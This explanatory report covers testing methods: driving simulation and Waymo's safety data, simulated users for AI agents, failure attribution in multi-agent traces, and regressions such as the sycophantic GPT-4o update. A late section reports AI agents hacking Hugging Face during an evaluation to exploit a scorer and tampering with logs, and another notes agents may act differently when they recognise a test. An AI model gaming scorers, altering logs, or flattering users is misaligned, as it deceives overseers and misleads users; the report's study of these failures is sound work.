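An *open-loop* test replays a recorded drive and compares the software's plan with what the recorded driver did. The software doesn't control the car, so if it plans to steer slightly left, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the software drives a simulated car, so the same error leaves the car off-centre at the next step and may grow. In a good simulation, other road users also react to what the car does.

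Replay takes few resources and is repeatable, but it predicts closed-loop driving poorly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes an experiment with 45 models in which even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted how well a model drove. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving software tested in both open and closed loop. Among seven systems, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path hardly predicted the closed-loop score. UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs of values in their table give about −0.14, and either figure could easily be due to chance.

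A newer open-loop score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, matched closed-loop results much better. It penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, and its rank correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.90 across eight systems. However, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score in replay and ranked third overall, came fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, because the closed-loop benchmark penalises cars that drive too slowly.

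*iPad* (2025), a paper on another driving system, compared 20 saved versions of its software and found that versions with better collision scores in replay tended to drive worse in the closed loop. The paper suggests this may be because the recorded traffic doesn't react when the software's car does something new. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) found correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 for models that process both images and text.

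These studies measure how well replay predicts a simulator's results, but the simulator may not match real roads. Waymo has reduced this problem by combining recorded and simulated driving. When a test driver takes the wheel, the recording no longer shows what the software would have done. As *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains, engineers start a simulation at that moment, let the software continue, and check whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else's recorded position. If it does, they simulate how the other people would have responded. Everything before the takeover comes from the recording, so only the last few seconds depend on the simulator.

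### From a description to a run

Most of Waymo's collision tests start from a situation that testers choose and describe, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle". The testers then set ranges for the details, including the car's speed, the pedestrian's pace and how much warning the car has. Picking one value from each range gives a *concrete scenario* that a computer can run.

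The number of runs grows quickly as more details vary, a problem engineers call *parameter explosion*. Six details with ten values each make a million combinations, and varying the weather or the colour of the parked vehicle adds more. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo explain how they keep the number manageable.

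The first limit is the *operational design domain*, the roads, areas and conditions Waymo designed the system for. If the domain excludes unprotected left turns across oncoming traffic, testers can drop every scenario that needs one. They also drop combinations that can't cause a conflict. They then compare the remaining list with police crash databases, recordings of ordinary drivers and events from Waymo's own cars, and add whatever is missing. When Waymo moves to a new city, testers add scenarios to cover what is different there.

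The team picks representative cases from the remaining situations instead of trying every value. It avoids filling the set with cases that any driver would survive or that nobody could. To check a group of scenarios, it varies the reaction time of a model human driver and tests whether the failure rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the team can't use the group to distinguish a good driver from a worse one, so it adds scenarios.

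Most scenarios use sensor data from a closed test track, where staff act out the conflict at safe distances and use mannequins when it is too dangerous for people. Engineers can then move the other vehicle closer or speed it up in the simulation. For high-speed crashes or trams, which are hard to stage on a track, they also simulate the sensor readings, including noise. A simulator that gives the planner a perfect list of objects tests only part of the product.

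### A model of an attentive human

To decide whether the software passes, Waymo compares it with a simulated driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), who is sober and watching the road when the danger begins. The driver's reaction time is based on data from real drivers and is shorter when the danger develops more suddenly. Waymo simulates the driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best outcome, an advantage no real driver has.

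The software must do at least as well as the reference driver, NIEON, in each group of similar conflicts, such as vehicles crossing its path. It must also match NIEON across all conflicts with vehicles, and separately across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so that good results with cars can't hide bad results with cyclists. Waymo counts both collisions and crashes whose predicted risk of serious injury reaches a threshold, which is 1.5% for a child pedestrian and 10% for an adult. NIEON reacts faster in tests with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass.

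Waymo's evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard comes from real crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal collisions in simulation and replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake with NIEON, a model human driver. This reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. The result is for the model human, not Waymo's software, and shows that many fatal crashes would have been less severe if the responding driver had been sober and watching.

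The test deliberately excludes conflicts that the Waymo car starts, later crashes that its evasive move might cause, and broken sensors, which Waymo covers through hazard analysis and other tests. Because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen, the results don't give a crash rate. Waymo estimates crash rates separately through *simulated deployments*, which run the software through large amounts of ordinary driving. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor road driving alone is enough to decide whether a system is ready.

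The comparison with NIEON leaves out how a careful driver would behave before a hazard appears. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Even if that estimate is right, it covers only what happened after the child appeared. A careful driver might have passed a school at drop-off time more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, is investigating how the software is meant to behave in such places.

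### Crash rates on public roads

After release, Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. The figures below cover the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
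| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three is few enough that luck could matter, but even nine crashes would be a reduction of about 85%. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so the row isn't a direct answer to RAND's question about deaths.

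The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. For injuries, Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, human drivers would look safer than they are, because Waymo has to report even very minor contact.

The result has remained consistent as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

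Waymo produced or took part in most of this research, though its crash data are public and others can repeat the calculation. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than NIEON. Waymo can't use attentive drivers here because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human figures leave out freeways. These limits could shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

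### Making simulated traffic realistic

Waymo checks its simulator by running the same software through the same scenario in simulation and on a test track, then comparing the outcomes. This is a good test of the simulated sensors and physics, including stopping distance, but it can't show whether the simulated drivers behave like real ones, because the other drivers on the track follow a script.

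Simulated drivers can behave very differently from real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, a program that generates simulated crashes for testing. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. In crashes from two earlier generators, the simulated drivers mostly kept accelerating into the car under test. Driving software may therefore do badly in such tests but well on real roads, and developers who tune it to pass them may make it too cautious.

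*TeraSim* (2025) shows why a simulated crash rate needs checking. The study ran the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated one crash every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The paper says this validates the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but it doesn't compare the result with Autoware's crash rate on real roads. The software may drive badly, the simulated traffic may be too dangerous, or both. Waymo can compare its simulated and real crash rates because it has hundreds of millions of real miles.

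### The cars that passed school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. In its recall filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to two parts of its software.

The problem came from an interaction between two parts of the software. An existing feature keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a release on 20 August added a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved it out of the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before. Testing the new prediction method for accuracy alone could have missed the problem, because it appeared only when the planner used the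 predictions.

It is unclear whether Waymo had simulated this situation. Its collision test would have passed the cars because nobody was hit, so a tester would have needed a separate check that the car obeyed the bus's signals. With that check, a fairly modest number of simulated encounters might have been enough to reveal the problem. Waymo said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week and received their 12 known citations over eight weeks, about one encounter in 1,300 led to a citation. At that rate, about 4,000 simulated encounters would have had a 95% chance of showing the problem at least once, provided that the simulated buses triggered it as often as real ones did.

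Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring. It tested a fix, updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. Austin's school district continued to report violations after the update, and had documented 23 by late January.

One of these had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. A simulation in which the assistant always gave the right answer would have missed this. Testers have to include the assistants' mistakes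 because the assistants are part of the product.

Regulators have mostly responded by investigating and demanding information. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report and sent Waymo a formal request for information on 3 December. The recall required Waymo to explain the defect and its remedy. NHTSA has since opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026.

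In two later recalls, Waymo was able to reduce the danger from software faults by narrowing its cars' operating domain before it knew how to repair the software. After finding that cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

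### Simulated customers for AI agents

Testers of AI agents have a similar choice between replay and simulation. Suppose the hypothetical shop replays last month's chats to test a new version of its support assistant. The new version asks for an order number, but the customer's recorded reply answers a different question that the old version asked. The rest of the conversation makes no sense. The shop needs a simulated customer that responds to what the new version says.

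A language model can play that customer. In the benchmark τ-bench, the model receives a goal, such as returning an item, and talks to an agent that has to follow company policy and use tools. A later version, τ²-bench, also lets the simulated customer take actions that affect the shared environment, according to *UserProxyBench* (2026). Such a test is a closed loop, and testers can repeat it thousands of times without involving real customers or money.

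But these simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. The models examined also often rated the agent higher than people did. The shop's assistant could therefore do well in simulation and still fail with a customer who is angry, forgets the order number or changes their mind.

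*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so a shop can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a good average score could hide bad service for those customers.

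A simulated customer can also make mistakes that testers blame on the agent, such as revealing information too early or never giving it. *UserProxyBench* therefore scores the simulated customer separately, but it checks only whether the customer follows its instructions. A customer that follows them perfectly may still not talk like a person. Developers have also begun to train agents with simulated users, which could make the problem worse, because an agent may learn to please patient, forthcoming customers and then meet real ones who may be neither.

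The environment around the agent needs checking too. Both studies with human participants tested the realism of the customers but not of the tools. A simulated refund service may accept a currency sign that the real one rejects. The shop could copy Waymo's test-track check by running the same conversations with a simulated refund service and with a test copy of the real one, then comparing what each does. Unlike driving software, highly capable agents may also recognise a simulation, as Astra did in AISI's tests, and then behave differently than in real use.

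Simulated customers are still good for finding failures and quickly comparing versions, as long as the shop confirms important results with people. The shop could also adapt Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver by giving the same difficult cases to the assistant and to trained staff, and requiring the assistant to do at least as well in each category of complaint.

Other parts of Waymo's approach are harder to copy when testing a chat assistant. A driving simulator can calculate where a braking car will stop, but no equation predicts what a customer will type next. Driving simulators also have trouble predicting other people's behaviour, but testing a chat assistant depends almost entirely on such predictions.

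The shop also has less control than Waymo over the situations its product will face. It can limit refunds to 50 pounds or switch off the refund tool at night, much as Waymo restricts its cars in bad weather. But customers can type anything into a chat window, in any language, so nobody can list the possible situations the way Waymo lists conflicts at a junction.

Finally, the shop has no agreed measure of harm, whereas Waymo can compare its injuries per million miles with decades of police records. A wrong refund, a leaked address and a cruel reply to a distressed customer have no common unit, and no public agency counts how often human shop staff cause them. The shop would have to decide how bad each one is and measure its own staff's error rate before it could claim that the assistant is safer than they are.

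## Finding the step that caused a failure

A night of testing with simulated customers could give the shop several hundred failed conversations. To fix the assistant, the team has to find which component went wrong in each conversation and at which step, a task researchers call *failure attribution*. Testers know what they changed in fault injection and ablation, but for an ordinary failure they have to work backwards from the trace.

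### What a trace adds to a score

If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the run scores zero whether the retriever fetched the wrong page, the model miscounted the days, the filter blocked the right reply or the refund tool timed out. Each of these failures needs a different fix. The last step is a poor guide to the cause, because the final reply may only repeat an error from a much earlier step.

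A full trace usually contains enough to tell these cases apart. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded which component acted at each step, everything it received, what it produced, and the arguments, output and status of any tool call. They also kept the task, the prompts, the list of tools and the system's code. A small program between the agents and the model copied and forwarded every request, so the agents needed no changes.

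Many logs keep only each component's output. If a component reports a 60-day return period, an engineer reading such a log can't tell whether the component misread the current policy or received an outdated page. The engineer would need to improve the prompt or model in the first case and repair the index in the second.

### Judging the outcome and judging the path

Testers can judge a run by its outcome, meaning the final reply and any changes in the world, or by its path, meaning the steps that led there, and the two verdicts can differ. If the refund tool is broken and the agent honestly reports this, the run fails on outcome even if every step was reasonable. In another run, the agent may pay the right refund after skipping the identity check or reading another customer's orders. In Ma and colleagues' fault-injection study, most runs in which the agent dropped a protection still had the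 right outcome.

Judging the path is harder because most tasks can be done in several acceptable ways. Testers who compare each run with a single reference solution will penalise an assistant for looking up the policy before the order instead of after it. It is safer to list only the steps the product must take and the steps it must never take. The mustlists and blocklists for the calendar agent are rules of this kind, and a program could check recorded traces against them. This would catch a skipped identity check, but it wouldn't explain why an assistant that broke no rule gave a wrong answer.

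### Asking a language model for the culprit

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles take turns. The tasks are questions that require work such as searching the web or reading files. A program called CaptainAgent assembled the teams behind 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

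Three experts divided the logs. For each log, an expert named the agent most responsible, the step where it made the mistake and the reason, and noted any doubt. The three then discussed every doubtful case until they agreed, and each checked some of another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For example, when a browsing agent had failed to find a fact, they had to visit the websites to see whether the fact was there.

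Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and says whether it contains a mistake. The search stops at the first "yes".
- **Halving.** The model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven questions.

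The table averages their results over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step, CaptainAgent logs | Right step, Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Halving | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log helped the model identify the responsible agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done. But on the short logs, this method found the right step less often than random guessing. Going step by step found it more often, though on the short logs it beat guessing by only about one point. It is also limited because the model must judge each step before seeing what the step led to. On runs of 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the right step.

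Combining two methods helped a little. When GPT-4o first used the whole log to judge which agent was at fault and then checked that agent's actions step by step, it found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One logs. This used almost nine times as much text as asking about the whole log at once.

A rough answer may still be useful. When given each log all at once, GPT-4o came within five steps of the mistake in 43% of the Magentic-One logs, which narrows the search in a log of 100 steps. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures, which may be enough for a team deciding which component to improve first.

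Attribution shows the team where to make a repair, and knowing what kinds of mistake recur would help them decide what repair to try. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) provides a taxonomy of multi-agent failures. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper's finding that HyperAgent, a system for writing software, failed on 74.7% of the coding problems in one benchmark, with failures arising at various stages.

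### How far accuracy has risen

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the logs therefore lack the information needed for a reliable answer. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, provides full traces of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a coding agent whose planning and editing modules count as separate components.

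On TraceElephant, the best method without replay used GPT-4o as an agent that could look up any step's input and output. When it was also given the correct answer or the test results, it named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Logging the inputs, which any team can do, therefore improved attribution more than most of the prompting techniques in Who&When did.

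Errors early in a run remained hard to find, perhaps because a bad plan can look sensible until the work that depends on it fails. For Magentic-One, accuracy in finding the decisive step was 8% when that step came early and 52% when it came late.

EMFA, by Liao and colleagues, is one of two methods from autumn 2026 that try to distinguish an early mistake from its later effects. It uses a language model to map which steps used information from which others. It then traces back from the final failure, marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and checks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidate causes. The model then judges, without rerunning anything, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

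The other method is SOAP, which Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* A small open model reads the log, and SOAP scores each step by how much the model's internal activity differs from the usual pattern in a collection of failed runs. It then adds to each step's score some of the scores of later steps that draw on it, so a long trail of odd behaviour raises the score of the step where it started.

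When GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the question, the best of the three original methods found the step that caused the failure in 16.6% of the short Who&When logs and 8.8% of the long ones. EMFA found it in 50.0% and 32.8%. SOAP found it in 47.6% and 34.5%, but was tested on only half of the logs because its developers used the rest to build and tune it. On the CaptainAgent and Magentic-One parts of TraceElephant, SOAP found the step in 35.7% and 23.2% of runs with one small model and in 42.6% and 30.4% with another. SOAP used only the outputs, so full traces might improve these figures.

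This is real progress, but the test sets are small. EMFA's 3.4-point lead over the previous best method, CHIEF, on the long Who&When logs amounts to two logs out of 58. SOAP's 34.5% is about ten logs out of 29. The two papers also disagree about CHIEF. Liao and colleagues report 45.6% on the short logs and 29.3% on the long ones, while Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured 25.9% and 14.9% when they ran it with GPT-4o on their test logs. Results from different papers can't be ranked against each other.

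The methods may also be fitted too closely to one benchmark. EMFA, for example, has rules for when to blame the author of a bad plan and when to blame the agent that carried it out. It worked better with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, than with three newer open models, which suggests that its developers fitted it closely to GPT-4o. SOAP needs no labelled steps to build its reference collection, but its developers used labelled logs from each benchmark to choose its settings. A stronger test would use new failures from current products. Testers can also check an attribution method on runs where they injected the fault themselves, so they know which step caused the failure.

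### Two definitions of the decisive step

An accuracy figure also depends on which step counts as correct. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues take a failed run τ, correct the mistake at step *t*, and call the resulting run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The decisive step under this *correction rule* is the earliest one whose repair would have led to success:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

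Chen, Wang and colleagues use a *no-return rule*. The decisive step is the earliest one after which failure was inevitable, whatever continuation *c* might have followed:

*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ up to step *t*, then *c*) = 1 for every possible *c* }

Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with a team of agents, and a customer asks to return an item after 45 days. The current return period is 30 days.

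| Step | What happens | Can the run still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator plans the work. | Yes |
| 2 | The order agent finds the purchase date. | Yes |
| 3 | The policy agent reports a return period of 60 days. | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 4 | The date agent concludes that the return is in time. | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 5 | The writer drafts a decision to pay the refund. | Yes, if the checker notices |
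| 6 | The coordinator sends the draft to the checker. | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 7 | The checker approves it without opening the policy. | No |
| 8 | The payment tool automatically pays the refund. | No |
| 9 | The writer drafts a confirmation. | No |
| 10 | The coordinator sends it to the customer. | No |

Under the correction rule, the answer is the policy agent at step 3. Repairing step 7 would also have prevented the failure, but step 3 comes earlier. Under the no-return rule, the answer is the checker at step 7, because until then the checker could still have stopped the payment. A method that always picked step 3 would be right in one benchmark and wrong in the other.

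Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on both benchmarks but describe all the labels as marking the step that introduced the error. SOAP is designed to shift blame towards earlier steps, which suits the correction rule. That shift could lower its scores on TraceElephant wherever a later component was supposed to catch the mistake.

Both rules are hard to apply literally. Language models vary from run to run, so there is always some chance that a writer will notice the wrong date, and hardly any failure is inevitable before the final step. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore count a chance of recovery only if a later component was explicitly assigned to check. If the shop had no checker, the no-return rule would also identify step 3, even though the policy agent had behaved the same way.

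The correction rule has trouble with runs that contain two separate mistakes. Suppose the order agent also picked the wrong customer's order at step 2. Repairing only the order or only the policy would leave the other mistake in place, and the run would still fail. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the steps after the repair also become correct. The rule then selects the earliest serious mistake, but no real rerun can guarantee that the later steps will go right.

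Human labellers disagree too. Before the three people who labelled TraceElephant discussed their answers, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The shop would do better to record both step 3, where the error entered, and step 7, where a safeguard missed it.

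### Replaying a run with one step corrected

The direct way to test a suspected step is to rerun the system with that step corrected. In the method Chen, Wang and colleagues tried, a language model first proposes up to three suspected steps and writes what each should have produced. The system reruns up to the suspected step, where the researchers change the input to steer the component away from the mistake. They then check over the next three steps whether the behaviour improves or the old problem returns.

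The replay stopped after three steps because later randomness and tool errors make the comparison less reliable, and because a badly designed system may fail again for another reason. It therefore tests whether a correction helps within those steps, not whether the whole run would have succeeded. Using the replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs.

Replays are hard to interpret because a failed run might succeed the next time without any correction. Suppose the shop replays a failed conversation from step 3, changes nothing, and gets the right result 40% of the time. One success after a correction is then weak evidence that the correction helped. The testers need two sets of replays, one with the correction and one without. If the correction raises the success rate to 70%, they need about 40 replays in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.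 Testing three suspected steps this way takes 240 replays for one failure.

Testers also have to restore the environment to its state at the suspected step, because a refund paid in the first run would change what the agent finds in the second. They can reuse recorded tool replies, as Mazumder and Lia did, until the corrected agent makes a call that the original run never made. After that, they need a test copy of the service. The correction can also mislead them. If testers tell the policy agent that the period is 30 days, the replay may succeed even though the agent could never have found this in the index.

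### Looking for inconsistent parts without known answers

These methods start from a run that somebody knows has failed. In many products, nobody has the right answer for every component, especially those in the middle of a pipeline. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests for consistency instead. It changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter, runs the system again and checks whether each component still responds as it should. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

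Their main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and calls one of five classifiers to read certain signs and signals. The researchers took images from a train's viewpoint and added fog, snow, blur and other disturbances at various strengths. The detector passes if it reports no new objects, keeps the same labels, and draws boxes that overlap the original ones by more than 90%. A classifier passes if its label stays the same.

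A test case counts as a failure if any component is inconsistent. The *failure contribution* of component *i* is the share of failed cases in which that component was inconsistent:

FC(*i*) = failed cases in which *i* was inconsistent / all failed cases

A component's share of the blame is its contribution divided by the sum of all components' contributions. If 100 cases fail, and the detector is inconsistent in 60 of them and each of two classifiers in 30, the contributions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, so the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%.

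In the railway test, the detector had the highest score for each of the ten disturbances in the published results. In fog, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The other three classifiers never ran, so the test provides no evidence about them. The scores for each disturbance should add up to 1, but the totals range from about 0.10 to 1.05, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

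Chowdhury and D'Souza stress that the scores show correlation, not cause. Their algorithm also penalizes a classifier when it runs on only one of the two images, the original or the altered one. If fog hides a speed sign from the detector, the speed-sign classifier doesn't run, and the algorithm still counts this against it. To find the source, the testers would have to give the classifier the same cropped image in both runs.

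Consistent outputs can also be wrong. For example, a classifier that read every sign as 30 would pass every consistency check. In a separate trial on three ordinary image classifiers, accuracy estimates based on consistency were within two percentage points of each model's actual accuracy. They still placed the wrong model last, though the bottom two were almost tied.

The shop could adapt the idea by adding a greeting or a spelling mistake to a complaint and checking whether the retriever returns the same pages and the model reaches the same decision. A language model's answers vary even for the same input, so the team should also repeat the unchanged complaint to measure the normal variation. This test would catch a retriever that returns different pages when a complaint contains spelling mistakes. It would miss the outdated returns page if the retriever fetched that page every time.

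### What agents' messages reveal about their motives

Traces can also show what agents were trying to achieve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the records for METR, a research nonprofit, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents wanted to learn how to exploit the automated scorer so that it would accept their cheats as solutions, and the hack became part of that research. Greenblatt's summary (2026) notes that the agents also tried to tamper with logs. A team that relies on traces therefore has to store them where the agents can't change them. The investigators didn't have time to read everything by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6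 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They noticed no lying in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Traces may not show where a motive came from, and The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

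## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and retesting after a change

Repairing the part that caused a failure changes the product, and any change can break something that used to work. A *regression* is behaviour that was acceptable before a change but isn't after it, and engineers look for regressions by retesting the product. One of the best-documented regressions to get past such testing came from an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

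OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, some of them for advice on personal matters.

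### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice about the update's withdrawal, attributes the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how the company trained and tested the update.

OpenAI updates a model partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery.

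Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal subtracts three points from a flattering answer's score and two of the changes each add two points. A flattering answer would lose one point overall with either change alone but gain one with both, so the model would learn to flatter. Separate tests of the two changes would not include that combination, but a leave-one-out comparison of the finished update would.

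OpenAI has published no such comparison, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Why the release went ahead

The update passed OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it, but the test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used in training. If users' approval was a poor guide to good answers, the test favored the same bad answers as the training.

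Some of OpenAI's expert testers did notice that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite their vague misgivings because the quantitative results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

A company would release very little if it blocked every release over a tester's feeling, but OpenAI could have turned the feeling into a test. The testers could have written a few hundred messages in which the user is mistaken or plans something rash, given them to both versions, and counted how often each one agreed. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it.

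By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the update had gone wrong. Late that night the company edited the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some volunteers try updates early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.

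### Anthropic's faults in software around unchanged models

A product can also get worse even if nobody has retrained its model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that runs its Claude models for customers.

On 5 August 2025, this software began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. A routine change on 29 August to how the software spread requests across servers made the error far more common, affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

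A wrong setting on 25 August corrupted some replies, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question.

A repair exposed the remaining fault. A language model picks each word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely candidates. Since December 2024, Anthropic had used a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely one. On 26 August it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and that fault began to affect answers.

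Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still give the right final answer. The tests were also noisy, and a fault in a few requests barely moves an average. If misrouted requests failed 30% of the time instead of 10%, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise only from 10% to 10.16%. To detect that reliably, testers would need more than 500,000 requests from before the change and as many from after it. If 16% were misrouted, about 1,600 from each period would be enough.

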